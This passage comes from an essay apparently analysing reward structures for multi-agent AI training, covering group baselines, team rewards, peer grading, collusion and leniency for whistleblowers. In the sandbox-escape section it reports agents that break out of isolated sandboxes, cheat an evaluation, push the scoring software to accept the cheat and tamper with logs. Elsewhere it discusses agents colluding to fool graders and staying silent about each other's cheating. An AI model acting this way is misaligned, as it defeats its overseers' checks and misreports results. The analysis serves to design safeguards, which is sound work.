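This follows from the arithmetic, and there is related experimental evidence. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied cases where an answer's score depends on the other answers in its group, as when a developer rewards variety. If two answers differ, both earn the bonus, and subtracting their average cancels it, so the model learns nothing from having given different answers. More generally, they prove that GRPO gives an answer's effect on the other answers' scores −1/(n − 1) times the weight it gives the answer's effect on its own score, which is the same ratio as between the two weights above.

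Researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. With two attempts per question, the usual method raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority's answer. Larger groups of attempts lowered the error only to 0.18. A corrected version of the method, which credits each answer with its marginal contribution to the group, lowered it to 0.08.

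These answers could not interfere with one another, so the experiment confirms the negative weight but does not show that agents would learn sabotage from it. To learn it, an agent would first have to try a harmful act during training, and in a large group the gain from harming one peer might be too small to distinguish from noise.

The method also fails if the agents share a reward. Each agent's score then equals the average, so every adjusted score is zero and the agents learn nothing.

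Both problems can be solved by subtracting an average score taken from other runs. Piche and colleagues did this when they trained models on social dilemmas. They grouped runs that started from the same random seed, so that the environment's random events were the same in each run. The average subtracted from an agent's score excluded the scores of the agents it met during that run.

### A shared interest in fooling the grader

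Agents in separate runs can still communicate if the computers they run on are not isolated from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although they ran in separate sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. *PROVE* (2026) treats the incident as a case of agents cooperating against the system meant to check them.

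This is the main objection to shared reward. The score depends on the measured result, so a false unit that passes the check scores as much as a real one. Under full team reward, it earns every member 10 points. Agents scored individually can also be tempted to share a trick for passing the check, because telling a peer about it doesn't lower their own scores.

The peer weight also determines whether agents have a reason to report each other. Exposing a peer's false unit lowers that peer's measured output by one, which changes the reporter's score by −b. The reporter gains 10 points in a two-agent tournament, gains nothing under an individual standard, and loses 10 under full team reward. A positive peer weight therefore protects colleagues from sabotage but also gives agents a reason to stay silent about their cheating. Rewarding marginal contribution doesn't solve this. Because the report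 is the agent's own act, it lowers the team result but not the amount subtracted from it.

Rivalry is not a dependable safeguard either, as the secret alliances in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment showed.

Another option is to reward agents directly for reporting cheating. The reward has to exceed what the reporter loses, and it should depend on an independent check, since otherwise agents could easily sabotage each other with false accusations. Canceling the whole team's score when cheating is discovered would give agents even more reason to stay silent, unless the agent that reports it keeps its own score.

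Competition authorities already use this exception. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. The paper proposes similar leniency for AI agents, with the largest benefit for the first to report. It also proposes dedicated whistleblower agents.

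They also discuss penalties, citing an experiment by Chica and co-authors in which learning programs that set prices for competing platforms reliably colluded. Collusion fell almost to zero as the experimenters increased a penalty for charging more than the market average. A high price is visible, but a falsified result can be punished only once someone notices it. Idowu and colleagues add that it may be hard to tell which agent caused the collusion, or to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. A developer could also escape a sanction by releasing a slightly altered copy of the agent under a new name. Hadfield and Koh therefore want AI agents to have registered identities, though they leave open how long a record of bad behavior should last.

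### Who should do the grading?

The obvious safeguard is a grader that gains nothing from the team's score, like the outsider who judged the tomato packers. The grader's own reward needs care too. *PROVE* describes agents that, like Cahyono's, can follow their rule only by rejecting all work. An agent that follows the rule is then told its verdict was wrong, because the work was correct. A grader rewarded for matching its verdicts to whether the work was correct would therefore learn to approve without evidence.

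An outside grader may also miss collusion that leaves no written trace. *Colosseum* (2026) compares an audit in which a language model rates the agents' messages for collusion with an audit of what the agents did. Checking actions matters most when agents can cooperate without saying so, since their messages may then contain nothing suspicious.

If agents must grade each other, assigning graders at random protects better against collusion when the pool is large. Li and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an author's ally reviews the author's paper. If the author has four allies and each paper gets four reviewers, the chance is about 15 percent with 99 other reviewers and 0.16 percent with 9,999. But if reviewers can request papers and the conference grants 10 percent of allies' requests, the chance is at least 34 percent however large the pool is. To keep it under 10 percent, the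 conference would have to grant fewer than 2.6 percent of those requests. Assigning more reviewers to each paper also helps. When Li and colleagues allowed requests and cut the number of reviewers per paper from four to two, the share of papers that an alliance of five got accepted through inflated scores rose from 30 to 46 percent.

Graders find it harder to favor an ally or punish a rival when they don't know whose work they are grading. Hiding the grader's name is riskier, because people in Harbring and colleagues' experiment sabotaged less when their victims would learn who had done it. A developer can get both benefits by hiding authors' names from graders and keeping a record of who graded what.

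Governments rotate officials so that they don't become too close to the people they oversee, and Idowu and colleagues list this among the practices that could carry over to AI. The behavior of newcomers in Cahyono's experiment suggests that rotation can break up collusion once the reward for it has ended, but only delays it while the reward continues.

There are good reasons to have one model do the work and a different model grade it. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, which a grader of the same kind may overlook. They also note that agents able to read each other's code could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so copies might not need the repeated contact that people rely on to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models can become more cooperative when they receive a signal that their partner is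 similar to them. They cooperated at lower similarity scores when cooperation benefited the partner more. A model that grades its own kind may therefore be most lenient when a good grade most benefits the model being graded, though the experiment tested games rather than grading.

Mixing different models removes one route to collusion but not the incentive to collude. Different models also colluded with each other in experiments by Cahyono and by Keppo and colleagues.

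### Comparing the reward structures

Full team reward and marginal contribution come closest to avoiding all three failures, but under both, the agents all gain from a false result, so the grader must be outside the team. In the table, n equal agents share an environment and each unit of output is worth 10 points.

| Reward | Peer weight | Motive for sabotage | Motive for collusion | Motive for free riding |
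|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | −10/(n − 1) | Yes | To hold back, if effort is costly | No |
| Own score minus the group's average | −10/n | Yes | To hold back, if effort is costly | No |
| Individual standard | 0 | Only over shared resources | To share ways of fooling the grader | No, but no reason to help |
| Individual standard plus a bonus for help | β | No, if the bonus depends on the peer's final output | To trade useless favors, if the bonus rewards the act | No |
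| Full team result | 10 | No | To inflate the team's result | No, but noise slows learning in large teams |
| Marginal contribution | 10 for changes the agent causes, otherwise 0 | No, if a full replay leaves out the harm | To inflate the team's result | No |
| Contest between two teams | 10 for teammates, −10 for rivals | Against the other team | To inflate a team's result, or for both teams to hold back | No, if each member gets the full prize |
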